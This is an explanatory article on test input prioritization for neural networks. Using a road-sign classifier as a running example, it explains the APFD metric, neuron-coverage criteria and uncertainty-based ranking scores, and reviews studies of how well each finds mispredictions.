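# Test input prioritization for neural networks: does it find rare dangerous behaviour?

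## Why test inputs are ranked and how a ranking is scored

Test input prioritization is a family of methods for testing neural networks when correct answers take a lot of work to obtain. The methods rank a pool of unlabelled inputs so that people can first check those on which the network is likely to be wrong. Researchers in software engineering and machine learning have worked on the task since about 2017, mostly with image classifiers. The survey *Test Optimization in DNN Testing* (DNN stands for deep neural network), by Hu, Guo and colleagues, covered 90 papers and found 14 different terms for the task among the 46 that dealt with finding failures.

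Suppose a company has trained a network to read road signs from camera images. Its cars have collected 10,000 new, unlabelled images, and the company can pay people to label 200 of them, which is its labelling budget. Suppose the network is wrong on 500 of the images, a base rate of 5%, though nobody knows this yet. If the company picks 200 images at random, it should expect to find about 10 failures. If it could put all the wrong ones first, it would find 200. Prioritization aims to raise the number of failures found from 10 towards 200.

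### Classifiers, labels and the oracle

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, here "stop", "give way", "speed limit 50" and so on. The network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, each of which computes a number from the numbers in the layer before. That number is the neuron's activation, and the list of activations that an image produces in chosen layers is its activation trace. The last layer gives one raw score z for each of the K classes, and a function called softmax turns the raw scores into class probabilities that add up to 1:

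p_j = e^(z_j) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

With three classes, raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the class with the highest probability, but that probability can be far from the real chance that the prediction is right. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (Byun, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a subtly altered picture that people see as an ostrich and a network labels a panda with 99% confidence.

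A network's probabilities and activations are available as soon as it has processed an image. The label (the correct class) is missing, and so is the oracle, which decides whether an output is correct. In most of this literature, "failure" means only a misprediction, which is an output that differs from the label. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) uses this definition for language models that classify program code. When the output is a number, such as a steering angle, testers also have to decide how large an error counts as a failure. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) averages results over thresholds from 0 to 25 degrees.

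The oracle is usually a person because, as Byun and colleagues point out, nobody would need the network if a program could supply the right answers. Li's doctoral thesis, *Test Input Prioritization for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), lists three things that make this human work costly. Several annotators often have to label the same input to make the answer reliable, test sets can be very large, and some labels require specialist knowledge. For example, Asgari and colleagues note that judging whether a piece of code has a security flaw may take a security analyst.

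### Ranking, selecting and generating

*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the task as finding, among all possible orders of a test set, the one that scores highest on some function. Testers can't search for that order directly, because scoring an order requires labels they don't have yet. Instead, a method computes a proxy for each input's chance of being mispredicted, using the class probabilities, the activations or a comparison with the training data, and then sorts the inputs by that proxy.

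Test selection is a related task that picks a subset of the pool to label, most simply by taking the top of a ranking. With a full ranking, the company can continue from image 201 if it gets more money. Some selection methods don't produce a full ranking, however, because they also remove near-duplicates from the chosen set, and whether an image is a near-duplicate depends on what else is in the set.

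Testers can also generate new inputs instead of ranking existing ones. A tester might darken an image of a stop sign or add fog to it, which should not change the right answer, and see whether the prediction changes. The new image keeps the original's label, which avoids much of the labelling work. However, Byun and colleagues caution that it is hard to say how likely such manufactured failures are to occur in actual use. Prioritization, by contrast, ranks only the inputs already in the pool, so if the cars never photographed a stop sign half hidden by a branch, no ranking can reveal that failure.

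Prioritization also uses ideas from active learning, in which developers who are still training a model choose the unlabelled examples that will improve it most. Testers instead have a finished network and want to find the inputs it gets wrong.

### From regression tests to mispredictions

Test prioritization comes from ordinary software testing. After changing a program, developers rerun its existing tests to check that the change has not broken anything, which is called regression testing. A large suite of tests can take a long time to run, and developers want to find failures early. In *Incorporating Varying Test Costs and Fault Severities into Test Case Prioritization*, Elbaum, Malishevsky and colleagues (2001) describe prioritization as scheduling these tests to meet a performance goal, such as increasing the rate of fault detection. They had already proposed a measure of that rate,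 the average percentage of faults detected (APFD).

Researchers on neural networks took over both the idea and the measure, but the situation differs in ways that matter for what the measure means. An ordinary regression test includes its expected output, so the verdict is free once the program has run, and the running is what costs time. With the road-sign classifier it is the other way round. Running the network on all 10,000 images is cheap and the verdicts are expensive, which is why a ranking method can use the network's output on every image before anyone labels a single one. (Large language models are a partial exception, since running them on a large pool is also expensive.)

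A failing test in ordinary software is normally caused by a fault in the code, such as a wrong comparison or a missing check. Once a developer repairs the fault, every test that failed for that reason passes. A neural network's misprediction can't be traced to a faulty line of code in this way, because all the network's weights together produce each output. Even a good network will make some mistakes, and the usual remedy is retraining, which can change the answers on other inputs too. Zhang and colleagues reserve the word "fault" for an underlying cause that may produce many mispredictions, and estimate the number of faults by grouping similar mispredictions into clusters.

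The original APFD uses the position of the first test that reveals each fault, so ten tests that fail because of one bug count as one fault. Most of the field simplifies this for neural networks by treating each misclassified input as its own fault, as in the version Li and colleagues use. If mud on the camera makes the network misread ten signs, that counts as ten faults.

### What the labels are for

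The company might use its 200 labels to find failures, to estimate the network's accuracy, or to improve the network by retraining it. Zhang and colleagues define each goal as choosing a subset whose size equals the budget. For finding failures, the best subset is the one on which the network's accuracy is lowest. For estimating accuracy, it is the one on which accuracy is closest to that of the whole pool. For retraining, it is the one whose inputs and labels, when used for training, most improve the network's accuracy on the remaining inputs. Hu and colleagues add a fourth goal, choosing the best of several models, but found only three papers on it.

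A set of inputs that is good for finding failures can be misleading for estimating accuracy. For example, a ranking that puts 120 failures among the first 200 images would be excellent for finding failures, but the network's accuracy on those images would be 40%, even if it were 95% on the whole pool. Asgari and colleagues describe the two goals as complementary but often in conflict. In their experiments, scores based on the network's uncertainty were good at finding failures early, and scores based on its internal representations estimated accuracy more reliably, although some statistical sampling schemes did reasonably well at both.

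The purpose a method was designed for is also an unreliable guide to what it does well. Zhang and colleagues compared 15 methods and found that those favouring a diverse set of inputs estimated accuracy better than those built for estimation. Other methods also did better at retraining than those built for it. An early result from Byun and colleagues supports this. They retrained four classifiers of handwritten digits after adding 600 new images to the training data. For the most accurate network, the 600 images ranked highest by softmax uncertainty gave a test accuracy of 97.95%, against 97.48% for 600 random images. For the least accurate network, the random images did better, with 90.57% against 89.93%. The differences are small, and Byun and colleagues did not repeat the retraining often enough for a statistical test, but the results give no reason to assume that the inputs a network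 gets wrong are always the best ones for retraining it.

The rest of the matter concerns the first goal, finding failures, and here everything depends on how researchers keep score.

### Average percentage of faults detected

Researchers compare rankings on a dataset that already has labels. They hide the labels, let each method order the inputs, and then use the labels to see where the failures were ranked. More than half of the failure-finding studies in Hu and colleagues' survey used only the original dataset's test set, where a network tends to do well because the images resemble its training data. The company with the unlabelled road signs could not compute APFD for its own pool without all 10,000 labels.

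For n inputs, of which m are failures at ranks r₁ to r_m, the formula is

APFD = 1 − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_m) / (n × m) + 1 / (2n)

If ten inputs include three failures, at ranks 1, 2 and 5, the failures' ranks add up to 8 and n × m is 30, so APFD = 1 − 8/30 + 1/20 = 0.783. If the failures are instead at ranks 8, 9 and 10, their ranks add up to 27 and APFD = 1 − 27/30 + 1/20 = 0.15. APFD is the area under a curve that plots the share of failures found against the share of inputs checked. The last term, 1/(2n), comes from joining the points of that curve with straight lines.

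| Ranks of the three failures | Sum of ranks | APFD | Found in the first three checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 0.850 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 5 | 8 | 0.783 | 2 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 15 | 0.550 | 0 |
| 1, 6, 10 | 17 | 0.483 | 1 |
| 8, 9, 10 | 27 | 0.150 | 0 |

A random order scores 0.5 on average. A perfect ranking scores less than 1, because m failures take up m places even in the best order. The highest possible score is 1 − m/(2n) and the lowest is m/(2n), so the maximum falls as the base rate rises. On one of Li and colleagues' test sets, which has 70,000 encyclopaedia entries, the network is right 99.03% of the time and the maximum score is 0.995. On another, CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 small photographs, the network is right 80.30% of the time and the maximum is 0.90. Scores from different pools are therefore hard to compare unless the base rates are known.

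Some researchers rescale APFD to get around this, which causes confusion when the rescaled score keeps the same name. Byun and colleagues divide the area under a method's curve by the area under the ideal curve and still call the result APFD. In their example, 20 inputs contain 5 failures and the two areas are 83 and 90, which gives a score of 92%. The standard APFD formula gives the same ranking 80.5%.

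### Counting failures within a budget

The main alternative, which is simpler, is to label the first 200 images and count the failures. This is closer to what the company cares about, because APFD also depends on the order of the other 9,800 images, which nobody will label. One ranking can have a higher APFD than another but find fewer failures among the first images checked. In the table, failures at ranks 4, 5 and 6 give a higher APFD than failures at ranks 1, 6 and 10, but a tester who can check only three images finds no failures with the first ranking and one with the second.

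Hu and colleagues advise against the raw count because it becomes uninformative when failures outnumber the budget. With 500 failures in the pool and a budget of 200 labels, two good methods might both select only failures and get the same count. A common correction, test-relative coverage, divides the number of failures found by the budget or the total number of failures, whichever is smaller. In this example, a method that finds 120 failures scores 120/200, or 0.60. The correction makes results at different budgets easier to compare, but two methods that select only failures still tie.

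The tester does not have to fix the labelling budget in advance. *AdaStop* (2026) proposes working down the ranking until the share of recent labels that reveal a failure drops below c/v, where c is the cost of a label and v is the value of finding a failure. If a failure is worth 20 times as much as a label costs, the tester stops when fewer than 5% of recent labels reveal a failure. In tests on three image datasets, rules of this kind found 65–84% of the failures and saved 70–91% of the labelling budget.

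### Equal weight for every failure

The stopping rule assigns the same value v to every failure, and both scores also treat all failures as equally important. Suppose that in most of its 500 mistakes the road-sign network confuses one speed limit with the next, but in three it classifies a stop sign as a speed limit. Those three are dangerous failures, meaning failures that would cause serious harm in use, however rarely they happen. Li's thesis describes a similar case, in which a highway camera system classifies an accident scene as safe, so nobody sends help in time.

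APFD depends only on the sum of the failures' ranks. If a misread stop sign at rank 3 changes places with a misread speed limit at rank 480, the score stays the same, even though the stop sign has dropped out of the 200 images that anyone will look at. Moving one stop sign from first place to last lowers APFD by only 0.002. A single failure can shift the score by at most about 1/m, where m is the number of failures, so each one counts for less when the network makes many ordinary mistakes. For comparison, on the clean CIFAR-10 photographs, Li and colleagues' new method scored 0.788 and the best older one 0.778. That pool had 1,970 misclassified photographs, so moving any one of them from first place to last would have lowered the score by about 0.0005.

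Elbaum and colleagues considered the severity of faults in ordinary software as early as 2001, but the standard scores for neural networks don't measure it. A ranking with a high APFD, or with 120 failures in its first 200 places, may put all three misread stop signs near the top or none of them. It could well put them there if the network's uncertainty is as high for those images as for its ordinary mistakes. But the score alone doesn't show whether prioritization finds dangerous failures or mostly finds common ones sooner.

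## Ranking by neuron coverage

Some of the earliest ranking scores for neural networks adapt code coverage, which programmers use to judge how thoroughly they have tested a program. The simplest version, statement coverage, is the share of a program's statements that run at least once during testing. Suppose a program has a bug in a branch that runs only when the input is one particular number. Tests that never supply this number can't reveal the bug, but the programmer can see from the coverage figure that some statements haven't run. Some safety standards set a target for statement coverage. For example, a European space standard requires 100% for software at two levels of criticality (Ma, Juefei-Xu et al., *DeepGauge*, 2018).

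Code coverage is almost useless for judging how thoroughly a neural network has been tested, because the program performs the same multiplications and additions for every input. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) ran ten random inputs through each of 15 networks, and the ten inputs executed all of the Python code in every case. What a network has learned is in its weights, so they proposed counting the neurons that a set of tests activates instead of the statements it executes. In their illustration, one neuron responds to noses and another to the colour red. If the network mistakes red-nosed faces for cars, the mistake appears only when both neurons are active, and ordinary test photographs contain few such faces.

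Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test input activates. For a set of inputs T and a threshold t,

NC(T) = (number of neurons with output above t for at least one input in T) / (number of neurons)

At a threshold of 0.75, the ten inputs that executed all of the code covered at most 33% of the neurons in any of the 15 networks.

### Where the analogy breaks

Neuron coverage depends on a threshold the tester chooses, because a neuron's output is a continuous number, whereas a program statement either runs or doesn't. At a threshold of 0.75, a neuron with an output of 0.7 counts as uncovered, although it still affects the next layer. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) make this objection in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, and they also object to treating each neuron as a separate unit. Pei and colleagues relied on findings that each neuron tends to pick out its own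 feature, but Yuan and colleagues argue that the neurons in a layer process features jointly and that their outputs often rise and fall together.

A more basic difference is that a neural network has no faulty statement to run. In a program, a faulty statement can't cause a failure until it runs, so a test must run it to find the bug. A network can misread a stop sign using the same neurons it uses to read other signs correctly, so tests of those other signs may already have covered them. Tests can therefore cover every neuron without revealing a failure, or reveal many failures while leaving most neurons uncovered.

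### From coverage to a ranking

This example uses a toy network with six neurons and a pool of five images. The table gives each neuron's output for each image, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 | Neuron 6 | Neurons covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 |
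| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 |
| E | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |

Image A alone activates 4 of the 6 neurons, which gives a neuron coverage of 67%. Adding image B leaves coverage at 67% because B activates only neurons that A has already covered. Adding image C instead raises coverage to 100%.

There are two ways to turn these numbers into a ranking. Total ordering sorts the images by how many neurons each one covers, which gives A, B, then C and D tied, then E. Additional ordering is a greedy method that repeatedly picks the image that covers the most neurons not yet covered. It starts with A, which covers four, and then picks C, which adds the other two. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers on testing with coverage and describes this second idea, ranking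 by contribution to coverage, as a way to cut labelling costs.

After A and C, every neuron is covered, so B, D and E all add zero and additional ordering cannot rank them. If E is the only image that the network misclassifies, total ordering puts it last and additional ordering places it arbitrarily among the remaining three. The usual remedy in ordinary software testing is to reset the count and start again with the remaining tests. Here that gives the order B, E, D, but the order still depends only on which neurons are active.

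In larger networks, too, a greedy ranking soon runs out of images that cover new neurons. Each such image must cover at least one, so a network with 268 neurons allows at most 268 of them, even if the pool contains 10,000. The real number is much lower, because each image activates many neurons at once. In a digit classifier of that size, Pei and colleagues found that an image activates about 84 neurons on average. Two images of different digits have about 46 active neurons in common, so the second adds about 38, while two images of the same digit have about 74 in common, so the second adds only about 10. A greedy ranking therefore tends to take images from different classes first.

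A higher threshold delays ties between images but doesn't prevent them. Once the chosen images have covered every neuron that any image in the pool can activate, all the remaining images are tied, even if coverage is well below 100%. With a threshold of 0.75, all 10,000 test images of digits together covered between 58% and 84% of the neurons in three classifiers.

### Finer measures

One response is to measure neuron outputs in more detail than active or inactive. Ma and colleagues record each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data. Their k-multisection coverage divides this range into k equal sections and measures the share of sections that the test inputs reach. Their boundary coverage uses two regions for each neuron, one below its lowest training output and one above its highest, and measures the share of these regions that the test inputs reach across all neurons.

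For example, suppose a neuron's outputs on the training data run from 0 to 10 and k is 5. Three test images produce outputs of 1, 3 and 12. The outputs 1 and 3 fall in two of the five sections, so the neuron's k-multisection coverage is 40%. The output 12 is above the range and falls in one of the two regions outside it, so the neuron's boundary coverage is 50%.

With k set to 1,000, a classifier with 148 neurons has 148,000 sections to cover, and a greedy ranking takes much longer to run out of them. Total ordering stops working, because each image reaches only one section per neuron and all images whose outputs stay within the training ranges get the same score. Boundary coverage avoids this problem because an image scores higher the more neurons have outputs outside those ranges.

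A measure can also be too fine for a greedy ranking to separate inputs. Ma and colleagues proposed recording which neurons have the highest outputs in each layer and counting the distinct patterns. On 5,000 photographs, two large image classifiers produced 4,999 patterns each. Almost every photograph adds exactly one new pattern, so nearly all are tied from the start of the ranking.

Yuan and colleagues dropped sections and thresholds and proposed a measure called neural coverage (NLC), which is based on how widely the outputs of a whole layer vary. For a layer with m neurons, it uses the covariance of every pair of neurons i and j, which measures how far their outputs rise and fall together:

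NLC of a layer = (1/m²) × (sum of |cov(i, j)| over all pairs i, j)

A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance. A network's NLC score is the sum of its layers' scores, and a more varied set of inputs should score higher. Yuan and colleagues tested this on a network that judges whether film reviews are positive. They compared a test set of 17,500 real reviews with two sets made by shuffling the words of only 100 texts, one the same size as the test set and the other ten times as large. Relative to the training data, the real reviews raised NLC by 1,280, the larger shuffled set by 133 and the smaller one by 11. Most of the older criteria ranked the larger shuffled set above the real reviews.

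NLC has its own problems, which Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) describe in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*. If two images give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, its variance is 100. If two more images give +5 and −5, the variance falls to 62.5, even though the tester has only added tests. Yuan and colleagues had foreseen this and update the score only when it rises, but that makes the result depend on the order of the images. Starting with +5 and −5 gives a score of 25, which then rises to 62.5, whereas starting with +10 and −10 gives 100, which the later images don't change. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. They also found that a single layer dominated the total. And since NLC has no maximum, a tester can't use it to decide when to stop.

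### Early evidence on finding failures

None of this matters much if the inputs that add coverage are also the ones the network gets wrong. The first evidence seemed to support that. Ma and colleagues took the 10,000 ordinary test images of digits and added 10,000 adversarial ones, which are images deliberately altered in small ways to make a network err. In one classifier, k-multisection coverage rose from 39.7% to 52.3% (with k at 10,000) and boundary coverage from 9.1% to 16.2%. They concluded that higher coverage potentially means a higher chance of detecting defects.

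The comparison doesn't show this, because the second set was twice as large and half of its images had been altered. Coverage might have risen just as much with 10,000 altered images that the network classified correctly. Kim and colleagues report that Yuan and colleagues later tried something similar, altering 1,000 test images in the manner of an adversarial attack but keeping the network's predictions unchanged. Yuan and colleagues thought a good criterion should score these images lower than the full test set of 10,000, but only NLC did. They concluded that the other criteria were responding to the alterations and not to errors.

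Criticism had begun by 2019, when Zenan Li and three co-authors published *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*. According to *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022), they studied natural inputs, meaning ones that nobody had altered to cause a failure, and found no correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of misclassified inputs in it. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) summarises their explanation. Adversarial inputs exist almost everywhere in the space that a coverage criterion divides up, so a search that alters images will find some whether or not it raises coverage. Misclassified natural inputs are sparse, so reaching a new region rarely reveals one. This is a serious problem for prioritization because it ranks natural inputs.

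A second study from 2019, by Dong and colleagues, found that networks with higher coverage were not necessarily more robust. Harel-Canada and colleagues reached a largely negative conclusion about neuron coverage in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). Taking coverage into account led them to find fewer test inputs.

*Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) removed the effect of size by comparing test sets of 1,000 images each. One experiment measured 200 such sets by sign-sign coverage, which checks whether a change of sign in one neuron can by itself flip the sign of a neuron in the next layer. The correlation between coverage and the share of adversarial images was −0.54, so sets with more failures tended to have lower coverage. The study also found no moderate or strong positive correlation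 for five other criteria. A ranking could in principle do better than these results for whole test sets suggest, but the results undermine the main reason to expect that.

### Language models

Most of this work used image classifiers. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven coverage criteria on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered versions of each. One had a small change that left the model's answer the same, such as "Htow" for "How". The other had a change that made the answer wrong, such as "medicwne" for "medicine". They then compared how much coverage each altered set added to the original texts, a comparison that was missing in 2018.

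The harmless changes added almost as much coverage as the harmful ones. In models that generate text one word at a time, harmless changes raised boundary coverage by 21.6 percentage points and harmful ones by 22.1. Ren and colleagues report that errors added 0.32% more on average, but the totals in their results give 0.28 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant for several criteria and fairly large in one case. With a threshold of 0.75, neuron coverage in the same models rose by 4.1 points with harmful changes and by 1.9 with harmless ones. Mostly, though, coverage rose because a text was new. A ranking based on it would probably mix texts that the model gets wrong with texts that are merely unusual.

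Coverage did better as a guide for generating inputs. Ren and colleagues altered texts at random until they had 10,000 new ones, of which 1,589 caused errors. When they also kept and further altered any text that raised neuron coverage, 1,604 did. Adding two more criteria, boundary coverage and a variant that looks only at unusually high outputs, raised the number to 2,045. The total gain is 4.56 percentage points, which matches the paper's abstract but not its introduction, which gives 3.35%. That is a useful 29% more errors than random alteration found, but nearly all of the increase came from the two added criteria. The result also shows that coverage can help a search that builds on the inputs it finds, which ranking a fixed pool can't do.

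The largest model in these experiments had 7 billion parameters and dates from 2023. Ren and colleagues found similar results in models from 110 million parameters up to that size, but much larger models remain untested. Measuring coverage also requires a model's activations, which companies that sell access to a model usually keep private. Some researchers now measure coverage of safety-related concepts inside language models instead of individual neurons.

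### Coverage as a measure of variety

Defenders of coverage can reply that it was meant to measure how varied a test set is, not to predict errors. The original experiments offer some support for this. Pei and colleagues generated images on which several networks disagreed, with and without the additional goal of raising neuron coverage. In three runs, adding that goal produced fewer disagreements but more varied images, as measured by their average pixel distance from the originals. In one run, disagreements fell from 871 to 776 while the distance rose from 238 to 283. Pei and colleagues considered the added variety worth the lost disagreements, because tiny changes to one failing image can produce any number of further failures with the same cause. However, pixel distance is a crude measure of variety, and a heavily altered image may still fail for the same reason as a lightly altered one.

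Ren and colleagues provide better evidence. They compared the original texts with sets made by slightly altering a small sample of them, much as Yuan and colleagues had done with film reviews. On classification tasks, coverage ranked the sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 combinations of model and criterion. They also compared 5,000 texts from two classes with 5,000 and 2,500 texts from a single class, and the order was as expected in 30 of 33 combinations. Several of the exceptions were at low thresholds, where coverage was already close to 100%, and others involved NLC.

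Kim and colleagues agree that coverage differs from the power to reveal failures. A set of only unusual cases might reveal many failures while covering little of what the network normally does, and they argue that a good test set needs ordinary cases too. They also distinguish coverage from variety. Two images that look almost identical to a person can produce very different activation traces, so whether a set is varied depends on whether the tester compares the images by eye or by their traces.

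Variety could still have some value for safety. Suppose mud on the camera causes 400 of the road-sign network's 500 failures. A ranking that predicts failures very well might use all 200 labels on muddy images, while a more varied selection would leave room for other problems, possibly including the three misread stop signs. In a 2026 benchmark, neuron coverage outperformed the other methods on a steering task. But the benefit depends on the dangerous images producing unusual activations in the network.

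*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) explains that this is a weakness because high neuron coverage implies that the tests exercised many of the features the network learned in training, but may simply mean that the test set has the same biases as the training data. Suppose the network never learned to recognise a stop sign half hidden by a branch. If it processes the visible half much as it would an ordinary speed limit sign, the image activates mostly the same neurons as those signs and adds almost nothing to coverage. That similarity would lead the network to misread the sign and would also give the image a low rank.

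## Ranking by the model's own uncertainty

Unlike neuron coverage, uncertainty scores use the class probabilities behind the network's answer. They rank an image higher the less clearly one class stands out. If the road-sign network gives "stop" a probability of 0.45 and "give way" 0.40, the image goes near the top, whereas an image with "stop" at 0.99 goes near the bottom. The simplest scores need neither training data nor activations, and they take almost no computation.

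### Four scores from the same probabilities

Here p₁ is the highest of the K class probabilities, p₂ the second highest, and so on. The table shows four common scores for two images, A and B, in a three-class task.

| Score | Formula | A = (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) | B = (0.55, 0.25, 0.20) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minus the top probability | 1 − p₁ | 0.500 | 0.450 | A |
| Margin (smallest first) | p₁ − p₂ | 0.010 | 0.300 | A |
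| Entropy | −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_K ln p_K) | 0.742 | 0.997 | B |
| Gini score | 1 − (p₁² + … + p_K²) | 0.510 | 0.595 | B |

For image A, two classes have nearly equal probabilities and the third has almost none. Image B has a clearer favourite, but both other classes keep a substantial probability. The top probability and the margin depend only on the leading classes, so they rank A first, while entropy and the Gini score use all the probabilities and rank B first. The top probability and the margin can also rank images differently. An image with probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 has a lower top probability than A but a margin ten times as wide.

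If the probabilities were accurate, the chance of a misprediction would be one minus the top probability. That is 50% for A and 45% for B, so A should come first. *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) explains the Gini score as the chance that two random draws from the class probabilities give different classes. With accurate probabilities, this would be the error rate of a network that picked its answers at random in proportion to them, but a real classifier always picks the top class. Real probabilities are often inaccurate, so this argument doesn't settle which score works best.

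With only two classes, all four scores rank the inputs in the same order. If the top probability is p, the other is 1 − p, so the margin is 2p − 1 and the Gini score is 2p(1 − p). As p rises from 0.5 to 1, the margin grows and the other three scores fall, so each sorts the inputs by p. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied all four to two networks that judge whether film reviews are positive. On a version of APFD rescaled so that a perfect ranking gets 1, all four got 0.785 with one network and 0.725 with the other.

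With more classes, the scores differ, but usually not by much. In the 18 test conditions that Li and colleagues used, which had between 4 and 100 classes, the best and worst of the four scores never differed by more than 1.4 percentage points of APFD.

The choice of score can matter more near the top of the ranking. Liu and colleagues also evaluated the first 500 inputs separately. For one network that sorts photographs into 200 classes, the four scores performed almost equally over the whole ranking (0.871 to 0.874), but in the first 500 inputs their results ranged from 0.820 for the margin to 0.903 for entropy. For a second network on the same photographs, the margin did best (0.905) and entropy did worst (0.886). A tester therefore has little basis for choosing one of them in advance.

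### The first comparisons

Byun and colleagues made one of the first comparisons in 2019. They trained four classifiers on 60,000 digit images from a standard dataset, MNIST, and tested them on a similar one, EMNIST. All four were right on at least 97.7% of MNIST's validation images, but their accuracy on EMNIST ranged from 95.7% down to 72.9%. On a rescaled APFD with a maximum of 100, ranking by entropy scored 94.8 for the most accurate classifier and 87.9 for the least accurate. A random order would score about 51 and 58 respectively, so the ranking helped the weakest classifier least. Byun and colleagues suspect that the cause is distribution shift between the two datasets. They also tried a score based on distance from the training data and another that uses dropout, a technique explained below, and both gave similar results to entropy.

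The Gini score is a baseline in most later work, including the 2026 studies by Li and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues. Feng and colleagues tested it on four image datasets, with two networks for each. They compared it only with coverage criteria, two of which use distance from the training data. For one digit classifier, the Gini score achieved 0.984 and the coverage criteria between 0.023 and 0.658, on a scale from 0 for the worst possible ranking to 1 for the best.

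The lowest of these figures, 0.023, is strange. It belongs to a criterion that records which neurons have the highest outputs in each layer. Only 86 of the 10,000 images were needed to reach maximum coverage, and the rest were tied, so breaking the ties at random would give a score close to 0.5. Instead, nearly all the failures came last, which chance can't explain. The Gini score's lead over the other criteria is still large. However, Feng and colleagues didn't compare it with the margin, the top probability or entropy, which they call "almost equivalent" to it. Their results support using output probabilities instead of coverage, but leave open whether the Gini score has any advantage over the other three.

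### Disagreement between versions of a network

Several methods run slightly different versions of the network on the same image and rank the image higher the more the outputs vary. The variation indicates how easily a small change to the network would alter its answer, which one set of probabilities doesn't show.

The best-known way to get different versions is dropout. Developers often switch off a random share of neurons at each training step to keep the network from fitting its training data too closely. They normally stop doing this after training, but if testers keep dropout on, each pass of an image through the network uses a different set of neurons and gives a somewhat different output. Byun and colleagues averaged the class probabilities over 10 or 100 passes and took the entropy of the average.

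This also works when the network outputs a number rather than class probabilities, because testers can use the variance of the outputs. Outputs of 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 suggest a stable prediction, while −0.3, 0.2 and 0.6 suggest an unstable one. Byun and colleagues tried this on TaxiNet, a research system that estimates an aircraft's distance from the runway's centre line and its angle to it while the aircraft is on the ground. They used simulated images of one runway. Outputs range from −1 to 1, and they counted an average error above 0.25 as a failure. The rankings scored 82.8 for one network and 74.9 for another with 10 passes, and 86.2 and 77.6 with 100 passes.

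For classifiers, the extra passes seem to help little. In the experiments with digits, even 100 passes did no better than ordinary entropy on the most accurate network and changed the score by about 0.1 on the other three. In *FAST*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) used 50 passes on eight image classifiers and got an average APFD of 82.3, slightly below the 83.0 of the Gini score from a single pass. They suggest that random dropout sometimes removes features essential to a correct answer.

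Another approach comes from mutation testing, in which programmers make small changes to a program to check whether its tests detect them. For a neural network, testers can change some of the weights, the input or both. An image whose predicted class often flips under these changes is probably close to the boundary between two classes. PRIMA, which Wang, You and colleagues published in 2021, mutates both inputs and models, then trains a separate ranking model on labelled examples to turn the results into a score. This takes a lot of computation. According to *ActGraph* (2022), PRIMA's running time grows with the number of inputs multiplied by the number of mutants, and the part due to mutated models also grows with the number of parameters changed. With 100 mutated copies of each image and 100 mutated models, a pool of 10,000 images would need about 2 million runs of the network. *MetaSel*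 (2025) leaves PRIMA out of its comparison because of the computation required.

The extra work doesn't reliably improve the ranking. When Li and colleagues tested PRIMA on unaltered images, it beat the Gini score on pictures of clothing, with an APFD of 85.4 against 83.7. It did worse on small photographs of animals and vehicles (70.0 against 77.2) and on house numbers (82.5 against 88.7).

Testers can save some computation by stopping early. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) ranks adversarial inputs by how many mutated models disagree with the original. After each run, it uses a statistical test to check whether it has enough results to decide if the input is sensitive to mutation, and it stops running that input once it does. For instance, if 90 of 100 mutated models have given the same output, the remaining 10 are unlikely to change the decision.

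### Changes across training checkpoints

Training also produces different versions of a network, which developers often save as checkpoints (copies of the weights). *Prioritizing Test Inputs for DNNs Using Training Dynamics* describes an earlier method, TDPR, which records how the prediction for each test input changes during training and trains a ranking model on features of that history. Training the ranking model took more than two hours in the slowest case that Liu and colleagues measured.

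Their own method, published in October 2026, avoids this step. It draws on neural collapse, a pattern that often appears late in training. In the last hidden layer, activations for images of the same class gather around a single point, and the points for different classes spread out at equal angles. The method uses the final layer's weights to measure how equal these angles are at each checkpoint. It starts with the finished network, then repeatedly adds the checkpoint whose measurement is furthest from those of the checkpoints already chosen, until it has 30.

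The method then measures the distance between each checkpoint's class probabilities for an image and those of the finished network, as half the sum of the absolute differences. If a checkpoint gives (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) and the finished network gives (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the distance is 0.3, because 0.3 of the probability has moved from the second class to the first. The method puts the image's average distance and one minus its margin on a common scale, then adds them to get the final score.

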